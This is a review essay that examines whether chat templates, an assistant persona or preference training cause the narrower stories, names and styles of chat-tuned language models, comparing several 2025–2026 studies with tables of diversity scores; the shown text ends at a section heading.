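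For news, travel and books, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 answers to a single request, had GPT-4o reduce each answer to one label, such as a topic or a title, and calculated the entropy of the labels. They define the entropy as normalized, meaning divided by its largest possible value, so no score should exceed 1. Yet every travel and book score is above 1, and some are above 4. They probably reported the entropy without normalizing it. If so, and if they used natural logarithms, Llama's recommendations went from the equivalent of about 4 equally common books to about 56. The news scores are harder to explain, since they stay below 0.22 for all five models but reach 2.4 in a later experiment with another model. The direction of these differences may be right, but their size is hard to interpret. This problem doesn't affect the story scores, which don't use entropy.

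### Which part of the template matters

Yun and colleagues also compared four forms of the same request on three of the models and three of the tasks. The first used the full template. The second kept the template's layout but replaced its special tokens with invented strings. The third replaced the tokens with plain labels, "user:" before the request and "assistant:" after it. The fourth was the bare request. The invented strings made the answers only a little more varied than the full template did. Plain labels increased variety somewhat more, and the bare request gave by far the most varied answers.

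This counts against the narrowest version of the format claim, in which particular tokens trigger the effect. It fits the persona claim better, because every form except the bare request shows that an assistant is about to reply. The plain labels do this in ordinary English. Among the versions with invented tokens, Llama's keeps the word "assistant" just before the answer, and Qwen's keeps a system message describing Qwen as a helpful assistant. That description doesn't seem essential, because Llama's full template had no system message in these tests, and removing the template still raised Llama's ROCStory score by almost as much as Qwen's.

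The layout also shows that the next text will be a reply rather than a chapter or a web page, and this alone might narrow the output. Keeping the labels but changing "assistant" to "novelist" could separate this effect from that of the assistant persona, but none of the four forms makes that change.

The template's effect appears in the first words of an answer. For 128 instructions, Yun and colleagues calculated the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each of the first 50 tokens. This entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. It was consistently lower with the template. Some of this difference would arise even if the stories themselves were equally varied, because a request without the template leaves open what kind of text comes next until the first words settle it. High entropy over those words doesn't mean that a story is less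 predictable once it is under way.

Two common remedies did little to close the gap. Raising the sampling temperature increased variety with both prompts, but less with the template. Asking the model to be creative while keeping the template barely changed its stories. In a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters, this request raised the WritingPrompts score from 0.329 to 0.343, while the bare prompt reached 0.477. On ROCStory and Story Cloze, the request closed about a sixth of the gap. It made travel recommendations more varied than the bare prompt did, but cut the entropy of book recommendations by more than half. Perhaps the model associates creativity with a few books.

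### Metaphors about time

A small experiment in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) comes closer to literary language. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models to "Write a metaphor about time", with and without the chat template, and collected 50 answers from each. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the images included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

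Kwon and Zou present the result with a two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings and these examples, but give no diversity score. The plot also pools the fourteen models, so part of the wider spread could reflect the models becoming more different from one another rather than each model becoming more varied. Still, time as a currency is a proper answer to the request, so at least some of the added variety consists of real metaphors.

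### Drift and degenerate text

Chat models learn to answer requests inside a template, so a request without one is unfamiliar. The extra variety may therefore come from answers that aren't stories. Suppose someone sends a model the request "Write a short story about a ferry's last crossing" ten times without the template. The model returns eight stories, a list of contest rules, and a single phrase repeated until it reaches the length limit. An embedding model will place the last two far from the stories, so semantic diversity will rise even if the eight stories are as alike as before.

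A few stray answers can raise the mean distance substantially. Llama's ROCStory score with the template was a mean distance of 0.192. If ten stories had that mean and a stray answer lay at a distance of 0.8 from every other answer, replacing one story with a stray would raise the mean to 0.314, and replacing two would raise it to 0.422. Llama's whole rise to 0.385 could therefore come from fewer than two stray answers in ten, on average. Yun and colleagues do not describe removing such answers before scoring.

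Kwon and Zou's main experiment gives some idea of how often bare prompts go wrong. They gave sixteen models 36 short openings with no template and no set topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down". They counted an output as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. By this standard, 6.8% of the outputs were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

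These rates may overstate the problem for fiction. The openings gave the models no task, and the outputs could run to 4,096 tokens. Repetition also began late, on average about 3,000 characters into DeepSeek's degenerate outputs and more than 6,000 into Qwen's. A metaphor or a very short story would usually end before that. Wandering off the task is the more serious risk for short stories, and counting repeated phrases doesn't detect it.

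### Training without the markers

Bare requests would be familiar input for a model trained on them. Yun and colleagues trained such a model in an experiment that separates the effect of format from that of data. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on a large public collection of instructions and answers. They trained one version on examples in the usual chat template and another on the same examples without markers or role labels. In a further condition, they drew the format at random from a pool of chat templates. In another, they added plain text of the kind used in pretraining, which made up a third of the training data.

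The last column below gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. The untuned base model scored 0.180.

| Condition | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and prompted with the template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 0.309 |
| Trained with the template, bare prompt | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 0.165 |
| Trained without markers, bare prompt | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.314 |
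| Templates mixed at random | 0.430 | 0.367 | 0.376 | 0.534 |
| One third plain text in the training data | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.407 | 0.318 |

Mixing templates hardly changed the story scores. Yun and colleagues suggest that the templates were too similar, since they all marked the speakers and their turns. Adding plain text helped a little more, mainly on Story Cloze.

The best test of format alone compares the model trained with the template to the one trained without markers, each prompted in the format it was trained on. Both used the same base model and examples. The model trained without markers was more varied on all three story tasks, by 0.101, 0.034 and 0.015, and did slightly better on IFEval. So the markers can reduce variety even when the data stay the same, and a model can follow instructions without them. But Yun and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the difference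 of 0.015 could easily be chance.

They conclude that the marker-free model performs on par with the template-trained model given a bare prompt. That is roughly true on WritingPrompts, where the marker-free model keeps 80% of the variety gained by dropping the template, but it keeps only 31% on ROCStory and 18% on Story Cloze. Most of the gain on these two sets of very short stories therefore disappears once the model has been trained to respond to bare requests.

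Some of the variety may have been drift from the instructions. The IFEval scores suggest this, since the template-trained model followed instructions slightly worse than the base model when given a bare prompt. Its score on grade-school arithmetic problems also fell from 0.394 with the template to 0.239 without it, which is below the base model's score. Without the template, the model seems to lose access to much of what fine-tuning taught it.

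The other explanation is that the marker-free model learned to answer a bare request as an assistant would. Training would then have produced narrow output in the new format too, as both the persona claim and the optimization claim would predict. The two explanations are compatible, and these figures don't show how much each contributes. Either way, a bare prompt doesn't isolate the template's effect on a chat model's stories, because it also changes how well the model understands the task.

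This experiment also tested only the supervised fine-tuning part of post-training, and only on one small model. Preference optimization might tie the narrow output more tightly to the markers or make it independent of them.

Yun and colleagues also compared answers to 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Each model wrote 32 answers to a question, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picked the best. The template-trained model won more often with its template than with a bare prompt, regardless of how many answers the reward model could choose from. The marker-free model did better still. The questions don't ask for fiction, and a reward model may score assistant-like answers higher, so part of the drop without the template could mean only that the answers sounded less like an assistant's. IFEval doesn't have that bias, and the drop there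 was too large to be explained by a preference for one style.

### Keeping the model on the task

Researchers can also reduce drift by giving the model the first words of a story. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 53 premises from WritingPrompts, each with 50 stories by people. For each story, the researchers gave the premise and the first 20 tokens to five chat models, which were versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt was a plain document with the words "The story is as follows:" before the opening. In the other, the instruction "Write a story" replaced those words, and the whole prompt was inside the chat template.

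The chat prompt again produced stories that were less varied in both meaning and wording (p < .01), except on the measure of wording for Llama 3.1. The stories also scored lower on quality, which Peeperkorn and colleagues measured by resemblance to human stories posted before chatbots were common. The AlpacaEval result seems to contradict this one because it uses a different standard of quality. Removing the template may make a model a worse assistant but bring its stories closer to those people write.

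Supplying the first sentence of a story is better evidence than a bare request alone, because the model is then unlikely to continue with contest rules instead of the story. But the two conditions differ in more than markers, since one prompt looks like a page of fiction and the other is a request for a story. The result would therefore also fit the idea that a page of fiction leads the model to write as an author other than the Assistant. The different openings also add some variety in both conditions.

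Peeperkorn and colleagues also gave the plain prompt to the base models, which Yun and colleagues did not do in their story comparison. The base models' stories were significantly more varied than the chat models' stories from the same prompt (p < .001). If the format claim were right, the two should have been close. Removing the template recovered only part of the lost variety. Of the training stages they examined, preference optimization reduced variety the most.

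Karouzos and colleagues kept the chat template but suppressed the reasoning that one line of Olmo 3 models writes out before answering. They did this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On almost every task, the final answers stayed as uniform as before. On WritingPrompts, semantic diversity rose by 0.046, about a seventh of what the model had lost since the base stage. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the weights, not in the format of the output. Their experiment supports this well for the reasoning text, but it doesn't contradict the results of removing the template, which it left in place. They also acknowledge that replies without reasoning are outside what these models saw in training, a problem that bare prompts share.

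### The Assistant without its template

Removing the template doesn't necessarily remove the Assistant. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Moir* while developing a way to update facts in a model without damaging its other abilities. They needed samples of what a chat model writes unprompted, so they gave a version of OLMo 2 only the token that marks the start of a text. The great majority of the thirty samples they print are worked mathematics, refusals or openings such as "Certainly!", and many contain fragments of the chat template that the model generated itself.

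When generation began with a single random token, the output ranged much more widely, over program code, quiz questions, essays and several languages. A few samples still turned into an assistant's reply. In one, the model broke off after the first word, produced the label for the assistant's turn and offered "a new story idea".

A bare request for a story is a stronger cue for the Assistant than either of these beginnings, because people so often ask assistants for stories. The repetitive outputs in Kwon and Zou's study also contain traces of the Assistant. Polite phrases such as "feel free to" or "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of those from Qwen models and from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, but in under 1% of DeepSeek's.

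In the sum over speakers, removing the template probably lowers the Assistant's weight, but not to near zero. The Assistant may then write some of the stories from a bare prompt, and other authors the rest. This makes it hard to tell why the chat models in Peeperkorn and colleagues' study stayed narrower than the base models. The Assistant may still have been writing some of the stories, or training may have narrowed every author.

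### What the scores leave out about voice

Nearly all of these scores measure meaning or topic, so a bare prompt that only brought in more subjects would raise them even if the harbour inspector narrated every story. The metaphors have the same problem, since "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Time is a currency we can never earn back" use different images in the same solemn, aphoristic voice.

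A few measurements come closer to voice. On the news task, Yun and colleagues found that news items written from the bare prompt varied more in length, number of sentences and share of content words. They also repeated fewer phrases from one item to the next. But phrases depend partly on topic, and in one of the paper's examples the template made most news items about science. Peeperkorn and colleagues' measure of wording, which counts sequences of one to four words, has the advantage of using stories. But it also depends partly on subject, and it can't detect a change of narrator.

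None of these experiments used an embedding built to ignore content, and none counted narrators or compared their attitudes. A better test would ask the template-trained and marker-free models from Yun and colleagues' experiment to write about the same subject many times, discard everything that isn't a story, and measure style variance in the rest. The non-stories have to be removed because a list of contest rules, for example, differs from a story in style as much as in meaning. Readers would also have to judge whether the narrators differ and whether the author behind them keeps making the same choices. So far, the evidence that templates narrow the literary voice is indirect. Templates narrow what the stories are about and probably reduce the variety of phrasing.

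### Testing the strongest public models

Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the companies apply the chat format on their own servers. Anthropic's API reference, *Create a Message*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, requires every request to consist of messages with assigned roles and describes the models as "trained to operate on alternating user and assistant conversational turns". A user can write anything in a message, including the title and first line of a story, but the reply still comes in the assistant's turn.

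As a partial workaround, users of some older Claude models can write the beginning of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, so a story can start in someone else's voice. Newer models reject such requests. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that connects programs to Claude, the restriction applies to Claude 4.6 and all later models.

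OpenAI once offered its main models through a plain-text interface called Completions. When it announced that it would retire its older completion models from January 2024, it labelled this interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models there. OpenAI's changelog for September 2026 lists GPT-6.1 Sol under two newer interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. The training experiment is also becoming impossible to repeat. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, customers who had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

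A model's developers can still omit the template, as Marks and colleagues did at Anthropic when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unformatted request for a poem about cats. Everyone else has to use models with downloadable weights. Kwon and Zou chose such models, including DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters, because a company's interface may add hidden instructions or alter the output. The published story scores come mainly from models a small fraction of that size, so it would make sense to repeat the comparison on the larger open models.

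## Experiments that compare training stages under the same prompt

Some developers publish a copy of their model after every stage of post-training, so researchers can give each copy the same request in the same template. This changes the weights while keeping the format fixed, whereas removing the chat template does the opposite. If the format claim is right, copies that have already learned the template should produce stories with about the same variety.

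### The same stories continued at four stages

Li and colleagues used four versions of an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters: the base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of RL. They cut off human short stories after 40, 60, 80 or 90% of their sentences and had each version complete each opening five times. Most of the stories (3,023) appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

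Besides style variance, the researchers measured emotion and what they call thematic motion. For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one main label, such as anger, curiosity or neutral. For thematic motion, they embedded each sentence by meaning, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is higher for a story that stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps than for one that moves on in equal steps.

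For the *New Yorker* stories, the main results were as follows.

| | Unevenness of topic jumps | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral | Style variance (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.104 | 20% | 21% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 47% | 33% | 13% | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 11% | 26% | 35% | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 8% | 14% | 43% | 0.49 |
| After RL | 0.081 | 8% | 13% | 45% | 0.52 |

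The emotion figures are relevant because attitude is part of voice. The base model's prose was much more heated than the human writers', and the final model's was much calmer. Some emotions faded, but sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT. The classifier matched its reference labels only about two thirds of the time, but it made the same kinds of mistakes on human and machine text. A simulation by Li and colleagues suggests that such mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it is.

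Thematic motion may be the measure that best reflects an author's habits. Li and colleagues read pairs of human and machine continuations and found that the human writers often moved from one thing to another without a transition, while the model wrote one. For example, one writer jumps from a night in a pub to election day, while the final model stays in the pub and describes one plan after another. Narrators as different as a harbour inspector and a nine-year-old girl could both tell their stories in such even steps, so this measure might detect an author's habit that a style embedding would miss.

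The base model received only the opening of the story. The SFT, DPO and RL versions received it inside Olmo's chat template, with a system message describing the model as a fiction writer and a request to keep the story's tone, style and narrative voice. The step from the base model to SFT therefore changes both the weights and the prompt, while the later steps to DPO and RL change only the weights. From SFT to RL, style variance fell from 0.84 to 0.52, the share of sentences expressing surprise or curiosity halved, and the topic jumps became more even. The template alone can't explain these changes, because all three versions had learned it and received it.

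A weaker form of the format claim could still be true. DPO might have narrowed only what the model writes after the template's markers, so that prompts without the markers still produce a wider range. Li and colleagues didn't test the post-trained versions with such prompts.

Each version of the model wrote five continuations of the same opening. The style variance among the five was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RL. By mean distance between continuations, however, the SFT version was 14% more varied than the base model. The base figure is somewhat noisy because the base model's continuations were short, but the SFT and DPO versions wrote continuations of similar length.

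The SFT version had learned both the template and the Assistant's role, yet it continued one opening in nearly as many different ways as the base model did. So in this model, learning the Assistant's role and invoking it with the template was not enough to produce the narrowest prose. The persona claim could still hold if SFT establishes the character only loosely and DPO makes it more definite. Under the optimization claim, DPO simply moved probability toward the kind of continuation preferred in its training pairs. Both accounts fit the results, and comparing the stages can't by itself distinguish them. Li and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism, though they cite work that traces the stock names in chat models' stories to preference data.

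The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection a story came from. Maximum mean discrepancy is about 0 when two sets of sentences have the same distribution of styles. It reached 0.61 between the human collections, mostly because *The New Yorker* differs from the other two, but never exceeded 0.01 between the final model's continuations of stories from those collections.

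Giving the final model more of the original story barely brought its style closer to the human style. Its distance on this measure was 0.524 after reading 40% of a *New Yorker* story and 0.509 after 90%, while the base model's distance fell from 0.296 to 0.168. Under the theory of simulated characters, a model infers its speaker from the text so far, so a longer opening should bring it closer to that speaker. The base model's result roughly fits this theory, but its distance is only a rough guide because its styles are scattered and overlap with human writing almost by default.

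The chat template complicates the comparison with the final model. For the base model, the opening and the continuation form one document, presumably by one author. In the template, the opening is in the user's turn and the continuation is in the assistant's, so the speaker changes where the model begins to write. The final model's steady distance could mean that the model switches to the Assistant's style at that point, or that training pulls every speaker toward one style. Having the post-trained model continue the bare opening, without the template, would help distinguish these explanations.

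### What an instruction does to the base model

The base model and the SFT version received different prompts, so some of the early change could come from the instruction rather than the training. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as plain text in front of the story. They recalculated the other scores on matching sets of stories, which is why the base model's style variance for *The New Yorker* is 3.02 here and 6.03 in the main results. These are the style variances for the three collections, again as multiples of the human level.

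| | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, opening only | 3.02 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Base, plain-text instruction and opening | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| After SFT, chat template | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| After DPO, chat template | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| After RL, chat template | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone took the base model most of the way to the final model's level. On a linear scale, its share of the total fall is

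$$\frac{3.02 - 0.70}{3.02 - 0.37} \approx 88\%.$$

On a logarithmic scale, which counts equal proportional falls as equal, the share is

$$\frac{\ln(3.02/0.70)}{\ln(3.02/0.37)} \approx 70\%.$$

The logarithmic figure is probably the better summary. The instruction divided the variance by 4.3, and everything after it divided the variance by another 1.9. This second reduction looks trivial on a linear scale because the base model's variance was so high.

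Both figures count the fall from three times the human level to the human level as narrowing, although few readers would miss that extra variance. If only the loss below the human level counts, the instruction accounts for 0.30 of a total loss of 0.63, or 48% (36% on a logarithmic scale). The instruction therefore explains between about a third and almost nine tenths of the narrowing in *New Yorker* continuations, depending on how narrowing is defined.

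On the other two collections, the instruction explains none of the drop in style variance. With the instruction, the base model's variance rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78 for Tell Me a Story and from 0.95 to 1.01 for StoryStar, while the final model's was far lower. The instruction didn't reduce thematic motion either, measured as the unevenness of topic jumps. For *The New Yorker*, the base model's figure rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human figure of 0.101, while the final model's was 0.079. For the other collections, it changed by 0.002 or less. The instruction had a small effect on emotion in *The New Yorker*, where conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 79% of the base model's sentences to 69%, compared with 21% for the final model.

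The base model's *New Yorker* continuations were probably unusual. In the main experiment they averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences, about 41 words a sentence, compared with about 16 for the human writers. Li and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which can make a base model ramble. If many of these continuations were disordered, the instruction may have reduced their variance mainly by making the prose more orderly. The instruction also brought topic jumps closer to the human pattern, which fits this explanation.

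The style narrowed only when the story came from *The New Yorker*, so it seems unlikely that the instruction caused this by making the base model write like someone answering a request, perhaps an early form of the Assistant. If it had, the same instruction should have narrowed the style of all three collections.

The control used no chat template, so the instruction had no special markers or role labels. A base model wouldn't have learned to connect those with the Assistant anyway. The control therefore shows what happens when a document begins with an instruction to continue a story, and neither the 88% nor the 70% is an estimate of how much the template narrows a chat model's voice.

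The StoryStar results are better evidence against a strict format claim. After SFT, the model's continuations had 45% more stylistic variance than the human ones. After DPO, with the same chat template and instruction, they had less than a third of the human variance. The collection has only 100 stories, but the uncertainty ranges for the ratio of model to human variance are far apart (1.19 to 1.67 after SFT and 0.27 to 0.36 after DPO). On Tell Me a Story, the ratio fell much less at DPO, from 0.58 to 0.51, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what the model is continuing.

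The effect also depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared base and chat versions from three other model families, without the stages in between. Emotion became calmer in all nine comparisons, but the change in style was less consistent. On *The New Yorker*, the chat version of Gemma 3 had about a fifth of its base model's style variance. Llama 3.1's variance hardly changed there, from 0.39 to 0.41, and rose on the other two collections. All three base models had less style variance than the human writing on *The New Yorker*, so the very high variance of Olmo's base model is not typical. These comparisons changed the prompt as well as the weights, but they still show that post-training doesn't always narrow style by this measure.

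### Base weights and chat weights in the same format

Li and colleagues' experiment did not include post-trained weights with a plain prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested that combination and found chat models still narrower than their base models. That result is the best evidence against the weaker form of the format claim. The two studies use different models and measures, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much the format and the weights each contribute.

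Peeperkorn and colleagues also followed two smaller Olmo models through their training stages. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, and the final RL stage of the newer model had little further effect. DPO caused a particularly steep fall in recall, the share of human stories that lie within the region covered by the model's stories. Precision, the share of the model's stories that lie within the region covered by human stories, tended to rise with post-training. The chat models were therefore writing plausible stories from a smaller part of the human range. Both measures use an embedding of meaning, so the models may have lost subjects and plots as much as voices.

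Their attempt to restore variety is also a useful test of weights against format. They call the method conformative decoding. At every token, the chat model and its base model both read the text so far, and the method combines their probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x_t) = \gamma \log p_{\text{chat}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is a possible next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the chat model. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which gives the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. They considered only the chat model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of its probability, because mixing in the base model without this limit often produced poor text.

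As an invented example of the limit's effect, suppose a story has reached "The ferry was" and the two models assign these probabilities to four possible next words.

| | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, top 95% only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 80% | 10% | 84% | 62% |
| late | 15% | 20% | 16% | 38% |
| sinking | 4% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| orange | 1% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The mixture makes "late" more than twice as likely. It can't produce "orange", the base model's most likely word, because the chat model gave that word almost no probability. The method can therefore recover options that are still plausible under the chat model, but not a way of writing that depends on words the chat model has made very unlikely. For example, it would not recover a child narrator who notices that the ferry was orange.

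Peeperkorn and colleagues kept the chat template in place throughout this test. Variety increased in four of the five models (p < .001), and precision held steady or improved slightly. This shows that the chat format doesn't force narrow output, since changing the weights' contribution was enough to make the stories more varied. The gains were modest, as one would expect when the chat model can filter out most of the base model's suggestions.

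The exception was Llama 3.1, whose stories for a single premise became no more varied and lost some variety of wording. The gap between its base and chat versions had also been the smallest, so the method had less variety to recover. Li and colleagues' finding that the same model's style hardly narrowed fits this explanation.

Mixing in the base model's probabilities would widen the chat model's range under either the persona claim or the optimization claim, so a wider range isn't evidence for one over the other. The base model's probabilities might bring in other writers if the Assistant writes the chat model's stories, or partly undo the narrowing if training has narrowed every writer.

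### Variety and quality in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues followed smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through the same stages. They took 500 story premises from WritingPrompts and collected sixteen answers to each. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models first write out their reasoning, which the researchers removed before scoring. The last row covers six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RL. The language model GPT-4.1-mini compared each version's stories with the base model's and chose the better one.

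| | Mean distance in meaning | Vendi score | Comparisons won against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 97% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

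Both final models won over 97% of their comparisons with the base model. A language model is an imperfect judge of fiction and may favour prose like its own. Karouzos and colleagues treat these win rates only as supplementary evidence. But a margin this wide suggests that many of the base model's stories had obvious faults.

Another of their scores points to one such fault, repetition. It counts how many different words and short phrases occur across the answers, adjusted for length. The base model scored only 0.23 on the story premises, and the final Instruct and Think models scored about 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues take the rise to mean that chat models find varied wording for the same content. But ordinary prose seldom repeats sequences of four or five words, so the low base score could also mean that the base model repeated itself. Sampling at the higher temperature recommended for the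 base model raised its score only to 0.36.

If many of the base model's outputs got stuck in loops, they would have inflated its scores, as stray answers to bare prompts can. The loss of variety among readable stories may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. For six tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic and programming, the researchers measured variety among correct answers only. Fiction has no correct answers, but someone could remove the repetitive and unfinished stories and recalculate the scores.

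Karouzos and colleagues removed only the Think models' written reasoning, not the chat template, so their results don't refute the format claim. They also don't report how they wrapped the prompts for the base and RL-Zero models. The step from the base model to SFT, which produced the largest fall, may therefore include a change of format, as it does in Li and colleagues' main experiment. The later steps are easier to interpret. From SFT to the final Instruct model, the mean distance fell by another 27%.

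One comparison supports the view that the training data matter as well as the format. The developers made the Instruct SFT model by training the Think SFT model further, and the stories became slightly more varied, with the mean distance rising from 0.240 to 0.276. Two teacher models had written the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this wider range explains the increase. The cause isn't certain, because the two stages also differ in whether the model reasons first, but the result shows that more training as an assistant doesn't always make stories narrower.

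### Reinforcement learning without an Assistant

The RL-Zero models seem to offer a way to separate the persona claim from the optimization claim. Their developers skipped SFT and DPO, so these models never learned from examples of an assistant's answers. They still went through a lot of optimization. The four original models each trained on about 105,000 prompts, and two updated models trained for longer. All six had 97% to 101% of the base model's semantic diversity on stories.

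The prompts also support the persona claim. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on these models, reports that the developers wrote simple prompts for each kind of task instead of using the chat templates from post-training. If optimization alone narrowed a model's fiction, one might expect some narrowing here. There was almost none, which fits the idea that a model needs an Assistant persona before its stories narrow.

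None of the runs had a reward designed for creative writing. Separate runs rewarded correct mathematics, working code and answers that followed checkable instructions, and a fourth run mixed these tasks with general chat. The optimization claim is that training concentrates a model on outputs that score well. It doesn't predict much change in outputs that aren't scored. The win rates suggest that the stories hardly changed, for better or worse, so we can learn little from these runs about how optimization affects storytelling.

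Results from the ordinary chat models are another reason for caution. Their last stage was also RL with mostly checkable rewards, and it too had little effect on their stories. The mean distance fell from 0.225 to 0.202 in the Instruct line and from 0.205 to 0.199 in the Think line. So this kind of RL has little effect on stories whether or not the model has an Assistant persona. The RL-Zero models kept their range mainly because they skipped SFT and DPO, stages that introduce the character, its example answers and the preference for some answers over others at the same time.

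RL-Zero didn't preserve variety everywhere, either. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the mean distance fell from 0.319 to between 0.155 and 0.178 in three of the six models, including the one whose training mixed in general chat. Optimization therefore appears able to narrow answers without SFT on an assistant's dialogues. However, the Vendi score for the same answers fell only from 2.2 to between 2.0 and 2.1, so the narrowing may be much smaller than the mean distance suggests. Because all these scores measure meaning, the RL-Zero results don't show whether the voices in the stories stayed as varied as their subjects.

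Starting RL from a base model doesn't necessarily exclude the assistant persona. The training prompt in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model has to write the assistant's part. The project also used a reward model to score answers to open-ended tasks from −5 to 5, so its training could in principle include fiction.

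A variation on that method could test the persona claim, which Olmo's RL-Zero models don't do. Researchers could train two copies of a base model on story requests with the same reward model. One copy's prompt would introduce the writer as an assistant, and the other's would present the story as a page from an anthology, without mentioning an assistant. If both copies' writing narrowed equally, the assistant persona would not be necessary for the narrowing. If only the first copy's did, the persona claim would have much stronger support.

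## Shared names, settings and plots across companies' models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each train their own Assistant and use their own chat template, so if their models write the same stories, the cause must be something the companies have in common. Under the format claim, the cause could be that every template marks the reply as an assistant's. This could explain why all the models write narrowly, but not why they write about the same subjects. Under the persona claim, the stories should be similar if the Assistants are nearly the same character, which is plausible because every company wants one that is helpful, polite and careful. Under the optimization claim, each model should concentrate on a few names, settings and plots, but these would match across companies only if the companies shared training data or trained toward similar tastes.

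Similar stories could therefore come from either a shared character or shared training. The details are more informative, because the models' stories share some features but not others.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four chat models five plain prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model. They used a language model to list the names, places and jobs in each of the 20,000 stories. They kept the words that at least half of the models used, then applied a statistical procedure to reduce these to a core of eleven: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven jobs such as keeper and clockmaker, and one place, the lighthouse.

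Of the stories, 88.3% contain at least one of the eleven words, and 51.2% contain "lighthouse". The word appears in only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people wrote for WritingPrompts, though those writers were responding to specific premises. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

A local news report, *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), quotes Hamilton as saying that language models "all tend to write the exact same one". The counts, in occurrences per million words, vary more between models than the quote suggests.

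| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

All four models write about lighthouses and keepers, but the name Gemini uses most is Elias, GPT's is Mara and OLMo's is Elara, while Claude hardly uses any of the three. A shared assistant persona might explain why the models write about lonely people who look after things, but not why one uses Mara most and another Elias, since neither name suits a helpful, polite assistant better than the other.

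A larger survey, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), also found that models share some favourite names but differ on others. It covered 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and model variants. With an ordinary prompt, a model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara and Elias were widespread, but Gemma 3's English stories favoured Tiber.

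When the researchers banned each model's twenty most common names, other names became common instead, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories, an effect they compare to squeezing a balloon. The ban still reduced repetition overall, as the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. The main drawback was that the names became less realistic. In the English stories, the share of names that appear in a US register of real first names fell from 52% to 20%.

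### Tracing the words to their source

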